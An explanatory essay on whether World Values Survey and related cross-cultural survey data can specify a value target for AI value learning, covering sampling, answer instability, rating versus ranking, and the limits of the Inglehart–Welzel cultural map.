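# Can survey data specify a target for learning human values?

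## What a value target is and what value surveys collect

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Designers need a value target, which is a description of human values that they can train the system to match or score it against. People disagree about religion, family, authority and much else, so designers have to decide whose values the target describes and how to find out what those values are.

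Large cross-cultural surveys seem to be a readily available source of data on human values. Since 1981, researchers in the World Values Survey (WVS) have asked people in more than a hundred countries many of the same questions, and anyone may use the answers for non-commercial research. Whether these data can specify a value target depends on what a learning system needs and how the surveys work.

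### Learning a goal from evidence

Daniel Dewey proposed the general form of value learning in a 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value". According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on a forum for AI alignment research, Dewey began by rejecting plain reinforcement learning, in which a system acts to maximise a reward signal. The reward only stands in for what the designers care about, so a system that is very good at maximising it can behave very differently from how they intended.

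Dewey's alternative starts from a pool of possible utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The system holds a probability for every function in the pool, revises these probabilities as it observes the world, and chooses the action with the highest expected value across the whole pool. In simplified notation, with *h* for everything the system has observed so far:

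Value of action *a* = Σ P(U | *h*) × E[U | *h*, *a*], summed over every U in the pool

Suppose a system that manages an apartment block has narrowed what the residents mostly care about to two candidates, safety and privacy. Hallway cameras are worth 10 if the answer is safety and −20 if it is privacy. Better locks are worth 4 either way. If the system gives safety a probability of 70%, cameras have an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, so it installs the locks. At 90%, cameras have an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7, so it installs the cameras. Evidence about the residents can therefore change the right action, even when the system's abilities and its knowledge of cameras stay the same.

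Survey answers could enter this scheme as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the update: P(U | answer) is proportional to P(answer | U) × P(U). The difficulty is in P(answer | U), the probability that someone with a given set of values would give a given answer. If a resident tells an interviewer that she favours cameras, the system should move towards "safety" only to the extent that people who care about safety say this more often than people who care about privacy. Someone has to supply that model of how values produce answers. Uncertainty over utility functions therefore shifts the specification problem from the goal to this model.

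The answers could instead be the target itself. Designers then skip the inference and reward the system for reproducing what respondents said, for instance the share of Mexicans who chose each option. This is much easier to build, and researchers have trained AI models on survey data in this way. But the system also learns to reproduce the answers of respondents who misread the question or gave the polite reply, which a system that treats answers as evidence can discount.

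### Which humans?

This leaves open whose values the utility functions should describe. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that alignment researchers tend to picture either a single user or the whole of humanity facing a catastrophe that nobody wants. Most uses of AI fall somewhere between. A household robot might serve a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and it can't please all five. An AI that advises an army platoon involves a procurement office, the lieutenant and several sergeants who use it, ordinary soldiers with their own worries, and civilians within range. Miller concluded that if humans aren't aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align any AI system with humans in general.

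One reply to Miller was that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as saving someone dying of cancer. Under this proposal, an AI could start with a definition of "human values" from its designers and a random sample of paid online workers, then update it by observing and interacting with people. This is close to proposing a survey as the starting point for value learning. Miller doubted that the agreement runs very deep, since some people regard mortality as natural and good and might object even to regenerative medicine. But he granted that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft. Cross-national surveys are one of the few ways to investigate how far agreement extends.

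*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. It defines alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups' values. On that view, a value target needs a stated population as well as a list of values.

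### Who runs the surveys and whom they reach

The WVS is a network of national research teams under a non-profit association with its seat in Stockholm. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study (EVS), an academic survey project based at Tilburg University. The two projects remain independent but divide the work. The European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) with the WVS Association gives the EVS primary responsibility for Europe and the WVS primary responsibility for everywhere else. Their questionnaires share a common core, and each keeps some items of its own. Where a European country can run both surveys, the preferred design gives half the respondents the full EVS questionnaire and the other half the full WVS one, with at least 1,200 people in each half. No respondent then answers both the EVS-only and the WVS-only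 questions, so researchers can't directly observe how answers to the two are related.

Researchers can merge the records of both projects into the Integrated Values Survey (IVS). The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports that the IVS contains 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022. Coverage is wide but uneven. The WVS country list up to 2022 includes Andorra and the Maldives but not Afghanistan, Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This is partly because national teams generally have to raise the funds for their own fieldwork.

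The World Values Survey's target population in each country is everyone aged 18 or over (16 or 17 where people vote at that age) who has lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. This excludes people in prisons, barracks and care homes. In Miller's five-person household, it also excludes the toddler and probably the teenager, while the grandparent is eligible but may not be able to complete an interview.

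Teams usually sample in stages, for example by randomly drawing districts, then households within them, then one adult in each household. WVS Indonesia gives the standard as coverage of at least 95% of the population, with some latitude to skip very small regions. For the seventh round of the World Values Survey, the South Korean team set a target of 1,200 adults and left out Jeju Island, which it put at less than 1% of the population. The European Values Study's *Methods and sample* describes a similar approach for the 2008 round, with multi-stage or stratified random samples of adults in every country.

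Up to 2012, the WVS required at least 1,000 respondents per country. For 2017–2022, it set an effective sample size of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a sample drawn in clusters needs more interviews to reach it. With 1,200 effective respondents, a national share near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. For a minority with 100 people in the sample, the margin is about ten points, which seriously limits any target meant to represent groups within countries.

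Sample sizes also barely depend on population. If India and Mongolia both just meet the minimum, one Indian respondent stands for roughly 800,000 adults and one Mongolian respondent for fewer than 2,000. This is harmless when comparing the two countries, but it matters a great deal if someone pools the answers to represent human values.

Interviewers mostly meet respondents face to face, but some countries use the web, post or telephone instead. The master questionnaire is in English, and each team must translate it into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. In a country with many small languages, some people in the target population may have no questionnaire in their own language.

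### Waves, and where the eighth one stands

Both projects work in waves, rounds of fieldwork that usually take several years. The WVS has completed seven: 1981–1984, 1990–1994, 1995–1998, 1999–2004, 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. The seventh did not close until April 2024, with late data from India (collected in 2023) and Uzbekistan. The seventh wave and the EVS fieldwork of the same period together comprise 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions, or about 1,500 respondents per survey.

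Wave 8 began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand. A year later the World Values Survey (2025) was still recruiting teams and aimed to cover more than 80 countries by the end of 2026. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis (2026) interviewed 1,200 people in March and April 2025, some at home and others through an online panel. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* (Policy Institute at King's) announces a £1m grant for the British survey, which will use random probability sampling, with fieldwork in 2026. Members of online panels have normally signed up to take surveys, so the two national samples may differ for reasons unrelated to Greek or British values. The European Values Study is on a later schedule, and its *Survey 2026* dates the first fieldwork to December 2025. No cross-national Wave 8 file appears to be public yet, so a value target built from the full data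 today would rest on answers given no later than 2023.

### What the questions look like

The core questionnaire for Wave 8 has over 200 questions, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, an account of the South African survey, and national teams can add up to 40 of their own. Three long-running questions, in paraphrase, give an idea of the format:

- How important is religion in your life? Very important, rather important, not very important, or not at all important.
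- Is abortion ever justifiable? A scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Interviewers ask the same about divorce, homosexuality, bribery and other conduct.
- Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful in dealing with them? The respondent picks one of the two.

Each person's interview becomes a row of numbers, and published results are mostly percentages. For example, diaNEOsis' *WVS 2025* (2025) reports where Greeks place themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right: 27.8% chose 1 to 4, 35.8% chose 5 or 6, 27.9% chose 7 to 10, and 8.5% gave no answer. Anyone who wants to use even this small result as a target has to make a choice, because the average is near the centre but more than half of the sample placed themselves away from it, and the people who gave no answer have no position on the scale.

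### Three other instruments

Researchers who compare cultures also rely on three instruments with quite different samples.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed his Value Survey around 1990. Respondents rate more than fifty items, such as equality or social power, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz sorts the items into ten basic values. His early samples were mainly schoolteachers and university students. The European Social Survey and two waves of the WVS have since used shorter versions of a later questionnaire with general populations.

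Geert Hofstede used about 116,000 questionnaires that IBM employees filled in between 1967 and 1973. He compared national averages and derived four dimensions from them, including individualism and power distance (roughly, how far people accept inequality of power). Surveying one company holds the employer constant, which helps when comparing countries, but IBM staff were not representative of any country's population.

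GLOBE, a leadership research programme that Robert House founded in the early 1990s, surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies. On each of nine dimensions, it asked them how things are in their society and how things should be. On most dimensions, the two sets of answers correlate negatively across societies. A designer who used the wrong set to measure people's values would rank countries quite differently.

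Since all three began with teachers, students, employees or managers, the WVS and EVS are the stronger candidates for a target that is supposed to represent whole populations. For their data to do that job, five things would have to hold:

1. The answers have to express values. Someone who says that you need to be careful with people may be describing her neighbourhood.
2. There has to be a usable summary of some 200 answers per person. The best known is the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places whole countries on two axes.
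3. The groups have to be comparable. It must make sense to put certain countries together, and a 7 on the abortion scale has to mean the same in Seoul as in Lagos.
4. The data have to be reliable, and stable enough to remain true for as long as the system is in use. LessWrong raises a further difficulty here, since an advanced AI could itself change the values that it is trying to learn.
5. There has to be a defensible way to combine people or keep them apart. An aggregated target merges many people's answers into one set of values by a stated rule, and somebody must justify the rule to those who lose by it. A pluralistic target keeps differing values separate, which leaves open what the system should do when the mother and the teenager want different things.

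## What a survey answer shows about a person's values

Before designers can use a survey answer in a value target, they need to know what the answer expresses and whether the respondent would give it again.

### Values, attitudes, preferences and facts

A value is a general standard of what is desirable, such as "honesty matters more than getting ahead." The encyclopedia article *Social Values and Norms* contrasts values with norms, which are rules about acceptable behaviour in particular contexts. An attitude is also narrower than a value. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* defines it as a normative view on a specific matter, such as whether nurses may accept gifts. A preference only ranks options, such as one clinic above another. "Most officials here take bribes" is a belief about facts, which may be false.

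A single survey answer can reflect both a person's values and her beliefs about the world. Suppose a respondent cares about honesty but believes that nobody gets a hospital bed without paying a bribe. She might rate bribery 4 on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, where 1 means never justifiable. If the hospitals improve, she might answer 1 next time, even though her values haven't changed. A system that interpreted her 4 as a weak commitment to honesty would be mistaking her belief about hospitals for one of her values.

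The social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as a lasting belief that some way of acting, or some goal, is preferable to its opposite. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, drew on his work to filter survey questions before making training data for AI models from the answers. They used three classes:

- Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. Example: children should be obedient.
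- Descriptive beliefs are perceptions of the world outside. Example: the election was rigged.
- Primitive beliefs are basic convictions about oneself or the universe that people hold with certainty, whatever the evidence. Example: God exists.

Only prescriptive beliefs count as values here. The scheme handles some WVS questions easily and others less so:

| Question, in paraphrase | Class | Complication |
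|---|---|---|
| Is abortion ever justifiable? | Prescriptive | The answer also depends on what the respondent believes abortion involves |
| Should children learn obedience at home? | Prescriptive | It may be practical advice for life in a strict society |
| Are elections in your country fair? | Descriptive | Supporters of the losing side may answer in protest |
| Can you trust most people? | Descriptive | "You need to be careful" is also advice |
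| Do you believe in God? | Primitive | Many people derive their prescriptive beliefs from it |
| Would you mind heavy drinkers as neighbours? | Unclear | Moral disapproval and fear of noise lead to the same answer |
| Do we depend too much on science and not enough on faith? | Unclear | It combines a claim about society with a judgement of it |
| How happy are you? | None | It asks about a state of mind |

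The team met such cases too when two of its members independently labelled 59 groups of related questions. They agreed on 79.7% of the groups and disagreed on 12. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.65. The team kept the 35 groups that either coder had called prescriptive, added six after a review and dropped the other 18. Borderline questions mostly stayed in, so some of the 41 remaining groups partly measure something other than values.

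The label "primitive" is also a loose fit. Rokeach's 1973 book divides beliefs into descriptive, evaluative and prescriptive ones. "Primitive" comes from an older scheme of his. As Psychology Roots' *Attitudes, Values, and Beliefs* summarizes that scheme, primitive beliefs include things like phobias and self-doubt, and beliefs about which authorities to trust are a separate category. Agarwal and colleagues use "primitive" for religious conviction and for personal practices such as attending services. Leaving out all of these convictions and practices is contestable. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses answers about God, heaven and life after death as indicators of a moral foundation, a broad type of moral concern. Belief in God doesn't by itself prescribe any action, but it is hard to understand what a devout respondent wants without taking it into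 account.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Sorting questions in this way assumes that respondents had a belief before the interviewer asked. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a panel of Americans who had been asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if they had flipped coins.

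On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, Converse found that people's answers from 1956 matched those from 1960 about as well as they matched those from 1958. If the answers differed because people had changed their minds, the match with 1960 should have been weaker, since there was more time for change. The result fits a population in which a minority hold a firm view and everyone else answers more or less at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes.

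Many WVS questions are about matters closer to people's lives than the regulation of electric power. In a panel from the 1970s, Converse and Gregory Markus found that answers on moral issues such as abortion were considerably more stable than answers on most other policies. So non-attitudes are probably a smaller problem for "how important is religion in your life?" than for questions about how to run the economy, which the WVS also asks.

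Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained unstable answers differently. They argued that most people have many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind. On this account, people don't answer at random, but most have no finished opinion to report either. The evidence came from an American election survey in which interviewers also asked people what they were thinking about as they answered. Respondents regularly raised points on both sides of an issue, and those with more conflicting points were more likely to change their answers in a later interview.

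Suppose a woman has ten considerations about a yes-or-no question, six for and four against. Each time someone asks, three come to mind at random and she goes with the majority, so she says yes two times in three. Her answers in two interviews would match only 5/9 of the time, or 56%. That is close to the 50% that coin-flipping would give, even though her considerations are the same both times. Now suppose an earlier question has reminded her of one consideration against. She will then say yes only if the other two that come to mind are both in favour, which has a probability of 15/36, or 42%.

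Real questionnaires can produce shifts this large. In an American experiment from 1948, just over a third of respondents would let communist journalists report from the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American journalists, the share was nearly three-quarters. Such effects aren't universal, though. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that changing a question's framing altered support in two of the four areas he tested, and that including a frame made answers only modestly more stable. Zaller later conceded that his model leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape. If a person has nine considerations on one side and one on the other, their answer hardly depends on which ones come to mind.

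In value learning, P(answer | U) is the model of how values produce answers. A common assumption in machine learning is that people are more likely to pick an option the more they value it. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the model also needs to include what the interviewer asked just before.

### What averaging can and can't recover

There is a good reply to all this, which is that noise averages out. If one person's answers to questions on the same topic correlate at *r*, and the errors are independent, the reliability of an average of *k* answers is:

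*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3, one answer has a reliability of 0.3, three together have 0.56 and ten have 0.81. Christopher Achen made a related argument in 1975, attributing much of the instability in Converse's data to vague questions rather than a lack of opinions. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged many answers per topic and found that Americans' positions appeared steadily more stable as they added questions, at best nearly as stable as party loyalty.

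Averaging over people also works. In a sample of 1,200, individual wavering mostly cancels out, so the estimated share of the country giving each answer is fairly precise even if no single person's answer is.

But averages have three limits as a target for learning values. The first is that they keep any error that respondents share. If every respondent, like the woman above, has ten considerations, the survey will show 67% in favour with one question order and 42% with the other, each with a small margin of error. Averages also keep differences between countries in how people use rating scales.

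Averaging a person's answers across questions also loses their view on each one. A respondent who accepts divorce and rejects euthanasia can get the same score for moral permissiveness as one with the opposite views.

The share of a country's respondents who say yes can't distinguish disagreement from ambivalence. Everyone in one country might be ambivalent and say yes two times in three, while in another country two-thirds might be firmly in favour and a third firmly against. Both surveys would report 67%. A designer would want to treat these countries very differently, since only the second has a minority that could object. Telling them apart requires interviewing the same people again, but the WVS draws a new sample in each wave.

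### Rating and ranking

Even a perfectly stable answer may leave out what a decision-maker needs most, which is how much weight a person gives one value relative to another. Suppose three residents of a city each rate both freedom and security 10 out of 10. The city is considering a surveillance programme that would add 3 units of security and remove 2 units of freedom. If each resident's weights on the two values add up to 1, the programme's net effect for her is 3 × (weight on security) − 2 × (weight on freedom).

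| Resident | Ratings | Ranks first | Weight on freedom | Weight on security | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 and 10 | Security | 0.40 | 0.60 | +1.00 |
| Berit | 10 and 10 | Freedom | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Carla | 10 and 10 | Freedom | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Ana and Berit gain from the programme and Carla loses. Nobody could predict this difference from their ratings, which are identical. Treating equal ratings as equal weights is the analyst's own assumption, and it gives the wrong result for Carla. Unequal ratings don't solve the problem, because rating one value 9 and another 6 doesn't necessarily mean that the first counts 1.5 times as much.

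Ranking the values helps a bit, because it separates Ana from the other two. But Berit and Carla both put freedom first and still disagree about the programme. Their views depend on whether their weight on freedom exceeds 0.6. To learn that, the city would have to ask how much freedom people would give up for a given amount of security, ideally in several versions with different amounts.

Rokeach himself preferred ranking. His Value Survey, which he proposed in a 1969 lecture, has people rank values (*Rokeach, Milton*, Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). The WVS uses both ratings and limited choices. *EthosGPT* (2025) put questions of both kinds to a language model. Some ask for 1–10 ratings of how important God is and how justifiable homosexuality is. Others ask people to pick two of four national aims (order, more say in government, fighting rising prices, free speech) or up to five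 qualities that children should learn. Another WVS question makes respondents choose between freedom and security.

Forced choices also have drawbacks. Someone who holds two values equally has to invent an order. A ranking also doesn't record how strongly a person holds each value, so someone who cares passionately about everything can look the same as someone who cares mildly about everything. Long lists are tiring, too. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) ran an experiment that showed different respondents a list of desirable qualities in children in different orders, and respondents chose qualities near the top more often.

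*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), used forced ranking with many more items per person. In the study, 35 people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, from 8 at either extreme to 28 in the middle, so nobody could give everything high priority. The researchers then used factor analysis to group people who had sorted the statements similarly.

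The team found three patterns of priorities, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The patterns barely changed when the team left out any one participant, so they don't seem to depend on a single outlier. But this doesn't show that the same three would appear in another sample, and the smallest rests on five people. The participants lived in 22 countries, but the team chose them for variety and the statements were all in English, so the group sizes don't estimate how common these priorities are.

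The researchers also had 12 language models rank the same statements 20 times each, and the results only weakly resembled the human patterns. Their main measures compare the human patterns with the ways in which a model's repeated rankings differ from each other, so a model that always gives the same ranking gets no score. A simpler check in the same paper correlates each model's average ranking with the closest human pattern. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Rewording the prompt also changed GPT-5.1's ranking greatly. Correlations between versions were only 0.10 and 0.30 in two settings, although these figures came from just three runs per prompt.

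Fixed quotas therefore show much more about priorities than ratings do. But they give only an order, not the weights that separated Berit from Carla, and sorting 140 statements is hard to fit into a survey that already has well over 200 questions.

### How well answers predict one another

If people's values were strongly correlated with one another, designers could ask a few questions and infer the rest. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) tested this with IndieValueCatalog, a dataset that turns WVS answers into statements such as "I never or practically never attend religious services". For each of 800 respondents, a language model received between 50 and 200 of that person's statements and predicted their answers to 39 other questions.

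Off-the-shelf models got 55–65% right. With 200 known answers per person, the results for three other methods were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common answer | 56.8% |
| Copy respondents with similar known answers | 66.6% |
| Best model trained on the survey data | 67.7% |

Knowing 200 things about someone improved the accuracy of guesses about her answers by about 11 percentage points over knowing nothing about her, but about a third of the guesses were still wrong. Newer models may do better. But the trained model barely beat the simple method of copying similar people's answers, which suggests that the answers themselves largely limit how accurate the guesses can be.

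Part of that limit is probably noise. Someone who knew all ten considerations held by the woman in the earlier example could still predict her answer only two times in three. Without interviewing the same respondents again, researchers can't tell how many of the wrong predictions come from wavering and how many from stable views that don't follow from a person's other views. Either way, designers can't safely infer someone's view on euthanasia from her other views.

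Agarwal and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a person's country from her answers 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance, in a sample of 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a person's answers can together reveal her country even if her country leaves most of her individual views open. For example, if 60% of people in one country and 50% in another would say yes to each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, guessing any single answer from a person's country would be little better than chance, but counting her yeses would identify her country about 84% of the time.

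### Are preferences the right target?

According to IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that behaving in line with people's preferences also means behaving in line with their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject it. They call the approach preferentist and identify four claims behind it:

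1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences.
4. It is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

Their main objection is that a preference records only that a person ranks one option above another, and leaves out the reasons and values from which the person constructed that ranking. Two commuters may both prefer the bus to driving, one because it is cheap and the other because of the climate. If they were then offered a cheap petrol scooter, they would choose differently, but a system given only their earlier choices couldn't have predicted this. Value surveys do somewhat better because they include direct questions about principles. But a 3 on the abortion scale, like a preference,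 doesn't show whether the respondent was thinking of scripture or of pressure on disabled parents.

Their other main objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. A small bonus for moving would settle the matter if she were indifferent, but it may change nothing if the values are incommensurable. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a single number, so any increase breaks a tie. A survey that makes her choose between freedom and security would record a clear priority that she doesn't have.

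Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Surveys could inform that negotiation, but their results wouldn't be the target.

The best reply starts from the paper's own concession that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would still give no guidance in a new situation, and any richer representation also has to balance detail against practicality. A defender of preferences can add that a system that has to act can't leave a trade-off unresolved. Whatever it does will favour freedom or security, so its designers may as well choose the weights openly. The paper also accepts this kind of learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values.

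This reply is fairly convincing for a system that allocates a city's budget, because the system has to settle on some numbers. It is weaker for an assistant that advises the would-be migrant, because the assistant can explain what she would gain and lose and leave the decision to her. Even for the budget, the reply only shows that somebody must pick the weights, and ratings of 10 and 10 don't justify any particular choice.

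## How factor analysis turns answers into a map of values

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map summarises each country's survey answers as a single point. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, national pride) at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values on the right, which prioritise personal freedom, tolerance and quality of life.

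Ronald Inglehart published an early version of the map in 1997 and later revised it with the political scientist Christian Welzel. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. If so, designers could describe a country's values to a learning system with two numbers. Whether that works depends on what information is lost in turning the survey answers into the map.

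### From answers to coordinates

The construction has five steps:

1. Choose ten indicators. Most are single questions, and two are small indices that combine several answers.
2. Average each indicator within each country. A country is now a row of ten numbers, and its individual respondents drop out of the calculation.
3. Correlate the indicators across countries. This gives a table with 45 different correlations, one for each pair. A high correlation means that countries with a high average on one indicator tend to have a high average on the other.
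4. Extract two factors. A factor is an underlying dimension that would account for many of these correlations at once. The first accounts for as much of the variation as one dimension can, and the second for as much as possible of what remains.
5. Rotate the axes and score the countries. A procedure called varimax turns the two axes until each indicator belongs as clearly as possible to one of them. Each country's scores on the two factors are its coordinates.

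*World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the questions and indices, describes the country scores as varimax factor scores on ten variables. Inglehart and Welzel have also measured the horizontal axis by adding up 12 items, and they report that the map looks much the same.

The model behind steps 4 and 5 is an equation for each indicator:

*z* = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + *e*

Here *z* is a country's average on the indicator, in standard deviations above or below the average country. F₁ and F₂ are the country's scores on the two factors. The loadings λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly the indicator is related to each factor, and are the same for every country. The remainder *e* is the part of that country's *z* that the two factors don't explain.

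The sociologist Wayne Baker worked with Inglehart on the version that most later work follows. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, analysed 65 societies and found these loadings:

| Indicator, in paraphrase | Pole | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Traditional | 0.91 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | Traditional | 0.89 |
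| Abortion is never justifiable | Traditional | 0.82 |
| I am very proud of my nationality | Traditional | 0.82 |
| More respect for authority would be good | Traditional | 0.72 |
| Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life | Survival | 0.86 |
| I am not very happy | Survival | 0.81 |
| I have not signed a petition and would not | Survival | 0.80 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Survival | 0.78 |
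| You have to be very careful about trusting people | Survival | 0.56 |

A country that is one standard deviation towards the traditional pole, and average on the other axis, should be 0.91 standard deviations above the average country in how important its people find God, but only 0.72 above it in wanting more respect for authority. Squaring a loading, such as the 0.91 for God, gives the share of the differences between countries that the factor accounts for. This share is 0.83 for God but only 0.31 for trust, so the horizontal axis leaves out most of the difference between high-trust and low-trust countries.

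Happiness and trust aren't values in the sense of the previous section, so a country could move to the right on the map because its people became happier, without anyone changing their view of what is desirable.

### What "more than 70 percent" refers to

Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, report that the two dimensions explain "more than 70 percent of the cross-national variance" in the ten indicators. The loadings above roughly reproduce this figure. Their squares average 0.64, and each indicator's smaller loading on the other axis makes up the difference.

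The 70% covers only the variance in ten indicators, out of some 200 questions, so it doesn't mean that the map contains 70% of what there is to know about human values. Inglehart had good reason to pick indicators that correlate, and a few factors can always account for most of the variance in such indicators, even if they miss much of what the rest of the questionnaire measures.

In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) looked for WVS and EVS questions that relate to Hofstede's dimensions. They started from 237 attitude items and kept 15, about six of which overlap with Inglehart's ten. Across 63 countries, these items produced three factors that explained 72% of the variance. Inglehart's analysis of much the same surveys also explained about 70%, but with two factors that have different names.

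The percentage also doesn't directly measure differences between people, because step 2 removes those before the analysis begins. Suppose differences between countries make up 20% of the variation in answers to a question, and differences among people in the same country make up the other 80%. A map that captured 70% of the variation between countries would capture 14% of the total. The real proportions vary by question, but the map can never capture more than the variation between countries.

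### Why the map can't be run backwards

A designer who has only a country's coordinates can make a best guess for each indicator by multiplying the loadings by the scores and setting the remainder in the equation to zero. The following invented example shows how bad this guess can be. It uses a simplified vertical axis, on which a country's score is the plain average of the five indicators. Higher numbers are more secular.

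| Indicator | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| God is unimportant | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Children should learn independence | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Abortion is justifiable | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Low national pride | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Less respect for authority | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Score on the axis | 0 | 0 |

Assume that the two countries also give identical answers on the other five indicators, so that they share a point on the map. But if the average country scores 4 on the ten-point abortion scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between countries, A's average is 2.8 and B's is 5.2. Running the equation backwards from that point gives 4.0 for both. A medical assistant that used this estimate would be too permissive for most people in A and too strict for many in B.

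Such a pair need not be rare. With a loading of 0.82, the typical remainder for abortion is √(1 − 0.82²), or about 0.57 standard deviations, so remainders of 0.8 should be fairly common. For trust, the typical remainder is larger, at 0.83.

Some real countries have nearly the same position on the map. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) lists the coordinates of 64 societies from the surveys of 1999–2001. India is at −0.53 on the vertical axis and −0.50 on the horizontal axis, and Poland is at −0.44 and −0.56. They are about 0.11 apart on a map that extends from roughly −2 to +2 in both directions. A system given only these numbers would have to treat Indians and Poles as having almost the same values.

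The same paper also shows that zero on the map is the position of the average country, so an AI model aimed at the centre would not be giving neutral answers. A country whose people averaged the midpoint on all ten scales would land at 1.48 on the vertical axis and −0.09 on the horizontal one. Of the 64 societies, South Korea was the closest to that point. Most publics find God important and are proud of their country, so midpoint answers look very secular by comparison.

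### Turning the axes

Step 5 requires a choice that the data don't determine. Two factors define a plane in which each country has a position relative to the others. Analysts can rotate the axes to any angle in that plane without changing how much variance the two factors explain together. Varimax rotation uses an angle that makes the loadings easy to read, but it can't identify which directions correspond to real forces in society.

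The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that factor analysis is a good guide to which plane to look at, a weaker guide to the axes and no guide to their names. National values had been moving towards the upper right as countries got richer. Hanson argued that small changes in values are unlikely to make a country richer straight away, so wealth must be driving much of the change. He therefore proposed different axes. One follows the diagonal from poor countries at the lower left to rich ones at the upper right, and the other runs from the United States at the lower right to Russia at the upper left. He interpreted the second axis as a contrast between putting family first and putting the larger community first, and suggested that countries with a long history of invasion had learned to favour the community.

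Turning the axes by 45° is simple arithmetic. If *x* is a country's self-expression score and *y* its secular-rational score, its new coordinates are (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*y* − *x*)/√2. Using the positions from 1999–2001:

| Country | Secular-rational | Self-expression | Poor to rich | Family to community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.60 | 2.22 | 2.70 | −0.44 |
| United States | −0.53 | 1.64 | 0.78 | −1.53 |
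| Russia | 1.08 | −1.86 | −0.55 | 2.08 |
| Mexico | −1.47 | 0.58 | −0.63 | −1.45 |

The United States and Russia are 3.85 apart on either pair of axes, and all other distances also stay the same, but the descriptions of the countries change. On the original axes, Americans are strongly self-expressive and somewhat traditional. On Hanson's, they are strongly family-centred and moderately "rich" in their values. Suppose an AI system has to advise an American whose ageing father wants to move in with her. A system that has learned that Americans prize self-expression might stress her independence, while one that has learned that they put family first might stress her duty to him, even though both would be extrapolating from the same point on the map.

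One of Hanson's readers objected that his interpretation was post hoc. Hanson had written that poor communities can't afford divorce, but one could equally argue that they can't afford the drain of bad marriages. The objection to his story about families and communities is fair, and it also applies to the original names, since someone chose "survival" and "self-expression" after seeing which items went together.

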